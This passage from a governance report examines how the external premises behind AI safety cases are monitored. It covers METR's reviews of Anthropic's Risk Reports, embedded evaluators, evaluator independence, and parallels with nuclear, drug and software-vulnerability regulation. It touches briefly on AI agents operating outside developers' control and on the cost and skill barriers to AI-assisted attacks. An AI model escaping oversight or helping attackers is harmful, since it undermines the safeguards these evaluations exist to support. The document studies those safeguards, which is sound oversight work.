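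A developer needs results on both refusals and capability to judge whether an open-weight model offers an attacker comparable help. A model that refuses almost nothing may still be of little use for a difficult attack, but a more capable next version that refuses just as little will be more useful.

Government priorities influence what these institutes study. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from its institute's name that June. The department told the renamed institute, CAISI, to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Those priorities favour work on foreign open-weight models. They also give CAISI a political reason to emphasize the faults of Chinese models over those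 of American ones, so it helps when CAISI publishes its methods and others can repeat the tests.

An international network of such institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. In December 2025 it too removed "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no power over developers or its own members. It may contribute most to monitoring by helping institutes agree on how to measure AI systems. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one of Meta's models in 2024, they found that small differences in method could change the results. If one institute's score for an open-weight model is ten points above another's, a developer needs to know whether the model has improved or the institutes ran the test differently.

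### What data trackers measure

Research groups such as Epoch AI collect prices, test scores and other data, much of it without needing a developer's cooperation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate is relevant to safety cases that assume attacks take scarce skill and money.

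The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has less than $30,000. Suppose an attack needs $60,000 worth of AI use at today's prices. If that price followed Epoch AI's trend, it would halve in a little over three months, and the novice could afford it. After a year, the same work would cost about $4,600. A safety case that treated $60,000 as a barrier would need a new estimate within three months.

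However, the average trend is a poor guide to the cost of any particular task. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold under the average trend. Cheaper AI also doesn't change the price of laboratory equipment. A developer could use the general trend to decide how often to check, and then estimate the cost of the specific attack it is worried about.

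In June 2026 Epoch AI assessed the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model helped find them in practice. This result also bears on the scarcity of skill and on premises about rivals' progress. If a developer had expected from the trend that models would reach a certain level of exploit-writing in November, a model seven months ahead would reach it in April.

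The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws is useful for a register because an attacker may lack only one of those skills. But Epoch AI assessed Mythos from public evidence, so on this question its assessment had much the same limits as a literature review. An organization with access to the model could have tried to fill the gap by testing how many new flaws Mythos helped people find.

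Even with access, evaluators are finding it harder to measure the abilities most relevant to AI research, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR had already encountered this difficulty when it reviewed an argument that Anthropic based largely on a staff survey.

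### Sixteen employees and a 50% box

METR's May 2026 review examined one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger that a model could automate research. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers at the company, and so could not automate AI research. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research of any kind was very low.

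Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work no longer distinguished between models because the models did too well on them, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with participants, some results from its internal monitoring for faster research, and an internal review of the report. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

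The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

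METR found other problems with the survey. Employees could see from its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, but did not follow up with people who had given reassuring answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it had only summaries of them. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

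METR's objections went beyond the survey. It argued that a model could speed up AI progress enormously by running every experiment while people chose the direction of research, so the danger would remain even if full automation were ruled out. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating research in a dangerous field. The lack of reports is itself an external premise, and one credible report would have undermined it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

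METR prepared two versions of its review. The updated one assumes that Anthropic would correct its report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Those corrections would make the report more accurate but would not fix the survey's main weaknesses. METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an answer option such as "below 1%", and measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research.

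By August, Anthropic was publishing more detail about how far AI was automating its research. thezvi reports that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a measure of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. These details address METR's point about partial automation, but they do not show that METR's review prompted Anthropic to publish them.

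METR's review took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, and covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic announced the much more capable Mythos Preview before the review was finished.

### The reviews that followed in the autumn

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of a much deeper investigation.

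| Section reviewed | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some monitoring results | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Misalignment, August report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |

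In the last of these reviews, published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers learned this nearly four months after the date the report described.

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

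The lack of redactions in the earlier reviews is less reassuring than it looks, because METR had seen much less that Anthropic needed to hide. With deeper access, METR could make a better-informed judgment, but outsiders were less able to check it.

The redactions also affect other companies' safety cases. If a rival's safety case assumes that no competitor will soon make a sudden leap, one of its external premises is how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. The rival can use METR's conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to withhold that evidence, since details of how it speeds up research could help the rival do the same.

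### Access on the developer's terms

In October Anthropic began giving METR much wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can no longer veto publication. METR had said in its spring review that it wanted to end general veto rights.

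Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. With only that access, they could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted its argument, but the Hugging Face case supports that argument.

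Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Much of the evidence comes from METR itself, which has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

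The hardest objection to answer is that a company can revoke an evaluator's access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody at the company asks. METR's published criticism suggests that this risk has not silenced it, but readers cannot know what it might have written under different access terms. Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, will at least take place even if the developer dislikes the previous auditor's findings.

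Whether a team of six is too small depends on the task. Working full time, six people could repeat the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case in about 13 days. Following everything a frontier developer does is a much larger job, so the team would have to choose what to look at.

### Money, secrets and shared staff

METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It is funded mostly by other donations, but it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. Its research would be more expensive if the companies withdrew this, which gives them some influence even though they don't fund METR.

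AISI helps fund METR, and METR has a small contract to give the EU's AI Office technical help. These links spread scarce skills, but they also mean that agreement among the three may not amount to three independent confirmations.

Commercial evaluators have a different problem, which is that they can have a financial stake in staying on good terms with the developer. In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. The money could help with the shortage of evaluators, but Accenture would have a large investment that a public quarrel with Anthropic could put at risk.

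Developers would be reckless to let outsiders in without some confidentiality protection, but that protection also limits what evaluators can do with their access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know the details, and they use code names.

Suppose one company's safety case assumes that no available model can plan certain attacks, and evaluators at a second company learn that its unreleased model can plan them. The evaluators have verified that the assumption is false, but they cannot tell the first company. A joint publication could convey the finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covered the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control. In a similar exercise on attack planning, METR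 could state that at least one of four companies had such a model, although readers might guess which one, as with pooled forecasts.

Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience helps them know what to ask developers for, but it may also make them more willing to trust former colleagues or reluctant to offend a possible future employer.

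### The OpenAI dismissals

People also move from institutes and evaluators to AI companies. Tomek Korbak worked at AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research before they joined OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired both of them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

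All three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

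The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about how its employees handled secrets, and the employees may have believed that the evaluator needed what they told it. Either way, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions, and they might not mention that an estimate of attackers' skill is out of date. A developer could reduce that risk by stating in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and letting the evaluator publish the rule.

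### Rules for choosing and protecting reviewers

Among the companies discussed here, Anthropic has published the most detailed rules on outside review. Version 3.4 of its policy requires a full outside review if Anthropic has concluded that a model covered by a Risk Report crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and if the report's public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. In other cases, a review takes place only if Anthropic chooses to have one or the Trust requests it. If a reviewer thought a model had crossed the threshold but Anthropic disagreed, the requirement would not apply.

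Anthropic consults its Board about the choice of reviewers and needs the Trust's approval. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family or romantic relationships with Anthropic employees or share a home with them. Anthropic should not use teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

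These rules would exclude the most obvious conflicts, but they do not mention close friendships, shared offices or past employment at Anthropic, the kinds of ties that worry Gyges. Stricter rules would exclude many of the people who know how a test of a frontier model can mislead, because they have worked at a developer or have friends at one. Publishing those ties, as METR has partly done, lets readers decide how much weight to give them.

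Formal reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of when the Board and the Trust do. Anthropic redacts only what the law prohibits it from sharing or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and it asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions. They may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

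A review under these rules begins with a Risk Report, so a strong new open-weight model would not trigger another review before the next report. Embedded evaluators are present between reports and could ask within days which of Anthropic's arguments assumed that no such model existed.

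## How do nuclear power, medicines and software security divide the same work?

The safety of nuclear plants, medicines and software depends on outside conditions that can change after a company has shown its product to be safe. Each field divides the work of dealing with those changes differently, and each arrangement has failed at some point. In the United States, the nuclear regulator decides what kind of attack a plant must withstand, and operators defend against it. Drug manufacturers look for harm from their own products, and the regulator looks separately. In software security, anyone can consult a public list of flaws, and each user decides what to do about them.

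### A regulator that describes the attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes a description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. One version covers sabotage that would release radiation, and another covers theft of material that could be used in a weapon. The descriptions have been in federal regulations since 1979, according to the NRC. An operator has to show that its guards, fences and procedures would stop the attackers described, but it doesn't have to estimate how many terrorists there are or what they can do.

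In nuclear power, the regulator monitors outside threats. The NRC's *Threat Assessment* says that staff follow intelligence reports, study terrorists' tactics and routinely contact agencies such as the FBI and the CIA. Every 12 months, they report to the commissioners on the past year's threats. If significant information casts doubt on a threat description before the next report, they notify the commissioners immediately. An on-call team also assesses reported threats at any hour and sends advisories to selected operators. The NRC therefore reviews threats both on a fixed schedule and when significant news arrives, a combination missing from the AI companies' frameworks.

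If the regulator's description is wrong, every plant prepares for the wrong attack. In the 1990s the NRC assumed three attackers and one insider who would supply information but not join the assault, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. This description had changed little since the 1970s and relied on two external premises, that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists were unwilling to die for their cause. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the NRC added a vehicle bomb but changed little else. The plot of 11 September 2001 involved nearly 20 attackers who were prepared to die. Comparing the plants' security plans would not have exposed the mistake because they all shared it, just as safety cases that rely on the same report share its errors.

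The NRC corrected its description of the threat in stages. It first ordered interim security measures in February 2002, five months after the September 2001 attacks, and issued a revised design basis threat in April 2003, more than 19 months after the attacks. Operators then rewrote their security plans, and the NRC reviewed and approved them all. The permanent rule, NRC (2007), took another four years. Plants could therefore strengthen their defences before the NRC had finished working out what they now had to defend against.

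Most of the NRC's threat analysis is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has set the threat too low in order to save operators money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the revision in 2006. It found that the NRC had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, which at least created the appearance of industry influence.

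If a plant operator relies on the police or other armed responders from outside the plant, the rules also require its plan to describe their role in detail and include measures to compensate if they are weakened or absent, according to the rule text in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. An AI developer that relies on its rivals' safeguards could likewise decide in advance what it would do if those safeguards disappeared.

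### Recalculating floods and earthquakes after Fukushima

Operators do more of the analysis when the danger is natural. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was designed for less than six. The operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. It treated the figure as unproven, commissioned further study, and gave the figure to the regulator only four days before the disaster. TEPCO had detected that a premise might be false, but in three years it neither settled the question nor strengthened the plant.

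In December 2011 the US Congress told the NRC to make operators re-evaluate earthquakes, floods and other external hazards "as expeditiously as possible". The following March, the NRC sent its *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (2012) to every power reactor licensee. Many of the plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s and still relied on hazard estimates made when they were designed.

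The work had several steps:

- Each operator confirmed within 30 days, under oath, that it had received the request, and it had 90 days to object if it could not comply with the part on hazards.
- It submitted its method for approval, then recalculated the hazards with the methods that companies used in applications for new reactors. For floods, these covered rivers, storm surges, tsunamis and dam failures.
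- If the new hazard exceeded the one in the plant's design, the operator examined how the plant would cope.
- NRC staff used the results to decide whether the plant needed further regulatory action.

The nuclear operators supplied the data and did the calculations because they knew their sites. The regulator chose the questions, set the standard for the methods and judged the answers. An AI regulator could check developers' estimates of attackers in the same way.

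The process was slow, however. The NRC staggered the work and gave the last plants until March 2015 to finish their flood studies, according to TMIA's *NRC Seeks Comment on Proposed Guidance for Examining Plant Response*, a copy of an agency notice. The most detailed earthquake studies took until about 2019. The NRC considered the wait acceptable because plants could already handle the most likely floods, and the new studies concerned very unlikely ones.

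The NRC also required new equipment before the studies were finished. In March 2012 it ordered plants to prepare for the loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause, and they bought portable pumps and generators. Most sites later reported at least one flood hazard greater than the one they had been designed for. In 2019 the commissioners made the equipment a permanent requirement, but they voted three to two to remove a draft provision that would have required operators to protect it against the newly calculated hazards. They left that question to reviews of individual plants. Seven years of recalculation gave the NRC much better information but did not automatically raise the standard that plants had to meet.

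Many other countries reassess their plants on a schedule. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a periodic safety review about every ten years, and EU law has required one at least that often since 2014. The operator compares the whole plant with current standards and knowledge, and the national regulator judges the result. After Fukushima, an NRC task force proposed that American operators also reconfirm their flood and earthquake hazards every ten years. The NRC chose instead to have its own staff watch continuously for new information. Continuous monitoring can catch a change sooner, but a scheduled review happens even if nobody has noticed a reason for one.

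### Two searches for harm from medicines

A drug manufacturer in the United States must report a serious, unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients can also report directly to the FDA, which searches the reports and can study health records itself. The manufacturer and the FDA therefore both look for the same harm, though the manufacturer usually has more data and a greater stake in the findings.

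The painkiller Vioxx, whose generic name is rofecoxib, shows how both can be slow to respond. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Over the next five years two of Merck's trials compared it with different alternatives:

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, reported in 2000 | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | Naproxen, an older painkiller | Heart attacks in 0.4% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen |
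| APPROVe, halted in 2004 | About 2,600 who had had bowel polyps | Placebo | 46 patients with heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events on Vioxx and 26 on placebo |

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the higher rate of heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck's researchers chose the second explanation, according to NEJM Clinician. Naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Comparing a new AI model only with a rival's model leaves a similar ambiguity.

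Merck designed the APPROVe trial to test whether Vioxx prevented polyps, but the results also settled whether the drug raised the risk of clotting events. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on placebo. The excess appeared after about 18 months of treatment.

Merck told the FDA on 27 September 2004 that it had halted the trial, and the next day that it would withdraw Vioxx. It announced the withdrawal on 30 September. Merck believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label, according to Healio's *Merck recalls rofecoxib due to increased cardiovascular risk* (2012), but withdrew it because patients had other treatments. Merck acted within days of a clear result, although Vioxx was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year.

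The dispute is about the four years before that. *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that neither Merck nor the FDA had met its responsibilities and that heeding the earlier warnings would have prevented the disaster. More than 80 million patients had taken the drug by then.

*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), a study in *The Lancet*, combined the trials in the order they became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 52 heart attacks among about 20,700 patients, and the risk of a heart attack was 2.3 times as high on Vioxx as on the alternatives. Observational studies suggested that naproxen reduced heart attacks by only about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR results. The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

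In Merck's defence, some other pooled trials had shown no significant difference between Vioxx and placebo, and observational studies conflicted. But that uncertainty was a reason to run a trial designed to measure heart risk. The evidence of possible harm justified such a trial long before it was strong enough to prove harm, and Merck had not completed one by 2004.

The FDA's own monitoring did not make up for this. The agency took until April 2002 to get the VIGOR results onto the label, partly because it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. One of its scientists, David Graham, found a higher risk in the records of a large Californian health provider, but did not present the results until August 2004, weeks before the withdrawal.

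Individual reports from doctors were unlikely to reveal the problem because heart attacks are common. At the rates in APPROVe, a doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would see an average of 1.5 clotting events a year instead of 0.78, and could easily put the difference down to chance. The records of 100,000 such patients would contain about 1,500 events a year instead of 780, which would be hard to miss.

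In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require label changes and new safety studies, and told it to build a system to actively search health records. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative the next year, and the full system began work in 2016. Insurers and health providers keep their records on their own computers. The FDA sends them a program that queries the records, and they run it and return summary results.

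AI developers could answer a regulator's questions about misuse in the same way, without handing over customers' conversations. For example, a regulator could ask each developer how many accounts with no sign of technical expertise had tried to write working malware that month. The developers would first have to agree on definitions, as Sentinel's partners did when they put their records into a common format.

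### One public list of software flaws

Software security has the closest thing to a shared baseline for AI, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which many organizations rely on. It gives each publicly known flaw its own number and a short record. MITRE, a nonprofit research company, maintains the list with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, copies the records into its National Vulnerability Database within about an hour. NIST analysts then add details such as how severe a flaw is and which versions of a product have it.

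Suppose a hospital runs 400 programs. Its security software can use enriched records to automatically pick out the new flaws that affect those programs. If the records aren't enriched, somebody at the hospital has to read the descriptions of the flaws or buy the information elsewhere.

Enrichment nearly stopped in February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes this to poor planning. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not compete for the renewal. CISA had supplied nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, but did not renew its support. The official in charge was unwilling to ask for more money.

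NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST never managed more than 5,000 in any month through the end of 2025. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST was slow even on the most urgent cases, taking longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of the 226 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

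CISA began its own enrichment programme in May 2024 but did not coordinate with NIST. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated work at least 21,000 times. NIST also declined to use CISA's data until March 2025 because its system could not show who had supplied the data. As the earlier model of disease surveillance predicted, a second source of monitoring does not simply add to the first. NIST's lawyers replied that CISA had duplicated a job the law gave to NIST, and that the inspector general had ignored NIST's legal duties. NIST nevertheless accepted all six recommendations.

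Careful people can also disagree about how dangerous a flaw is. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had pairs of its own specialists score 69 flaws, the two scores were identical for only eight. NIST said its analysts have months of training and double-check every score. But the test suggests that AI developers and reviewers would need detailed instructions before they could expect to agree on, say, how much a new open-weight model helps an attacker.

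The CVE list nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE's $57.8 million contract was due to expire on 16 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025), but CISA extended it the evening before. The extension lasted 11 months, Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports, and some members of the programme's board planned a separate foundation to run the list. In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online report carried by longform.social (2026).

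The US government has been the only funder of the CVE list, though the whole world uses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* calls the list a global public good and argues that other countries should help pay for it. CISA wants to keep the leading role and warns that private stewards would have conflicts of interest. Both positions have merit, because a single government can withdraw its money at short notice, and a company that sells security products might gain from controlling the list. The International AI Safety Report has a similar weakness.

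The surge in CVE records in 2026 put far more pressure on both systems. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records that year by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Forecasts went out of date within weeks. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, and in May the inspector general had projected only that the total would surpass 60,000.

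The CVE list kept publishing because many organizations share the work of issuing numbers. NIST's central team, which enriches the records, could not keep up, as NIST's Harold Booth acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The team enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but at that pace it would have covered well under half of the records in 2026. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only records that met certain criteria, such as those affecting critical software. It moved most of the older backlog to a category called "Not Scheduled".

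Both agencies are now trying to adapt. In August NIST asked the public how to modernize the database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA followed in September with a framework for improving the quality of CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). It is too early to tell whether either effort will work.

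The number of records is a poor measure of danger. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws. The count also grew because more organizations may now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that for this reason does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, a system's exposure and the possible damage to the business. Only the organization that runs the system knows its exposure and the possible damage.

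CISA makes priorities easier to set by cataloguing the small number of software flaws that attackers are proven to have exploited. Federal civilian agencies must fix any flaw in the catalogue within two weeks, whatever their own view of the risk. Otherwise, the government leaves most judgments to users.

### Who does each task

| Outside condition | Detect | Verify | Judge | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
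| Attackers who might target a nuclear plant | NRC, with intelligence agencies | NRC | NRC sets the threat and approves security plans | Operator |
| Floods and earthquakes at a nuclear plant | Scientists, operators and NRC staff | Operator recalculates; NRC checks | NRC | Operator, under NRC orders if necessary |
| Harm from a medicine | Manufacturer, doctors, patients and FDA | Manufacturer and FDA | Manufacturer and FDA | Manufacturer or FDA |
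| Flaws in software | Researchers and software makers | Software makers, CVE participants, NIST and CISA | Each user | Software maker writes the fix; user installs it |

In all three fields, the company that runs the plant or sells the product does much of the work of acting. The fields differ mainly in who judges whether action is needed. The NRC can decide for every plant because it licenses all of them and has read their security plans. No central body could do that for software, because none knows which systems every hospital and bank uses. AI safety cases are in between, because there are few enough frontier developers for one body to read all their cases, but most of the details currently stay inside the companies.

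When responsibility for judgment overlaps, either party can act, but each can also wait for the other or for more data, as Merck and the FDA could after the VIGOR trial of Vioxx. Splitting the tasks completely would have created a different problem, because if the FDA alone had looked for harm, it would have lacked the trials that finally showed it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers' actions change the outside conditions that other developers' safety cases depend on, whereas a nuclear plant that builds a higher sea wall does not change the tsunami its neighbour faces. Suppose 200 attackers divide equally among five developers' models, so that each developer faces 40. If one developer strengthens its safeguards and its 40 attackers spread evenly among the others, each of the other four now faces 50. A regulator that reviewed the five safety cases separately, as the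 NRC reviews sites for floods, could approve all five while each still assumed 40 attackers.

The design basis threat is a closer comparison because terrorists, like attackers who use AI, can choose the least protected target. The NRC deals with this by holding all plants to the same standard. But attackers can download open-weight models from developers outside an AI regulator's reach.

Merck cited the availability of other treatments as a reason to withdraw its drug Vioxx, since patients could switch to them and be better off. An AI developer may instead cite the alternatives available to attackers as a reason to keep its model on the market.

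AI also has far less incident data than medicine. APPROVe recorded 72 clotting events in a controlled comparison. In the earlier worked example, successful attacks rose from an average of one every five years to 1.2 a year. If these attacks occurred independently, there would be an 18% chance of at least one in any given year before the rise, and a 30% chance of none in the first year after it. Someone who relied on the number of successful attacks to detect the change could easily react to bad luck or wait too long. Monitoring attackers' tools and failed attempts would give more data, although estimating harm from it is harder.

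Nuclear security has the same shortage of incidents, and the NRC deals with it by describing a hypothetical attacker instead of counting attacks. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by telling developers to assume a novice with $30,000 and the best open-weight model. But terrorists' abilities had apparently changed so little between the 1970s and the 1990s that the NRC saw little need to revise its description, and it was still caught unprepared. The AI regulator would have to revise its description with every important model release.

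Slow reassessment would be an even bigger problem for AI safety cases. American nuclear operators had three years to finish their flood studies, and the rivers did not change much in that time. If open-weight models are up to about a year behind the best closed ones, a safety case that relied on that lead would have been out of date for about two years by the end of a three-year study.

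## Who should do which task for a given premise?

No single party is well placed to detect, verify, judge and act on changes in every external premise, so the best division of the work depends on the premise. Developers that rely on the same premise can still share much of the detection and verification.

### Four tests for assigning a task

Four questions help to decide who should do what:

- Who sees the change first?
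- Who can verify it?
- Who loses by reporting it?
- Who has the power to act?

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) use a similar method to decide who should write tests of AI models. They first identify the organizations with the skills, money, model access and security clearance that a test requires, then prefer those that are fast and independent. If a capable organization has a conflict of interest, they consider whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how soon. By the same reasoning, a developer that would lose by reporting a change can still monitor for it if somebody else can check its findings.

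In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, proposes dividing responsibility by each party's control over AI systems, access to information and ability to respond. These criteria leave out incentives. A developer would score well on all three but might still have a reason to stay silent.

Judging whether a safety case still holds requires knowledge of the case and independence, so the developer and an outsider normally need to share this task.

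### The three premises, task by task

| Premise | Detect | Verify | Judge | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model offers comparable help | Government institutes and data trackers | Government institutes and outside testers | Developer, with an outside reviewer | Developer |
| Attacks take scarce skill and money | Developers, security firms and intelligence agencies | A public body that can combine their evidence | Developer, with an outside reviewer | All affected developers |
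| Rivals keep comparable safeguards | The rival's staff and outside testers | Outside testers, some of them working inside the rival | Developer that relies on the premise, with an outside reviewer | The rival, or a regulator if it refuses |

**Open-weight models.** Anyone can see the release of an open-weight model the day it happens, so the harder task is finding out how much the model helps an attacker. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government institutes write the tests for detailed help with advanced biological weapons, since writing them may require classified information. For cyberattacks and for biological information that is already public, they propose that public bodies fund outside groups to write the tests, and possibly require AI companies to write some too.

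A strong open-weight model can help one developer's safety case and undermine another's, so a developer may be too eager or too reluctant to report it. An outsider should verify the finding either way. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the developer can respond only by changing its own model.

Developers, security firms and intelligence agencies each have only some of the evidence about attackers' skill and money, so any of them could mistake a local change for a general one. Their incentives also differ, because an alarming finding may cost a developer sales but help a security firm sell its products. A public body with access to all three kinds of evidence could weigh them against each other.

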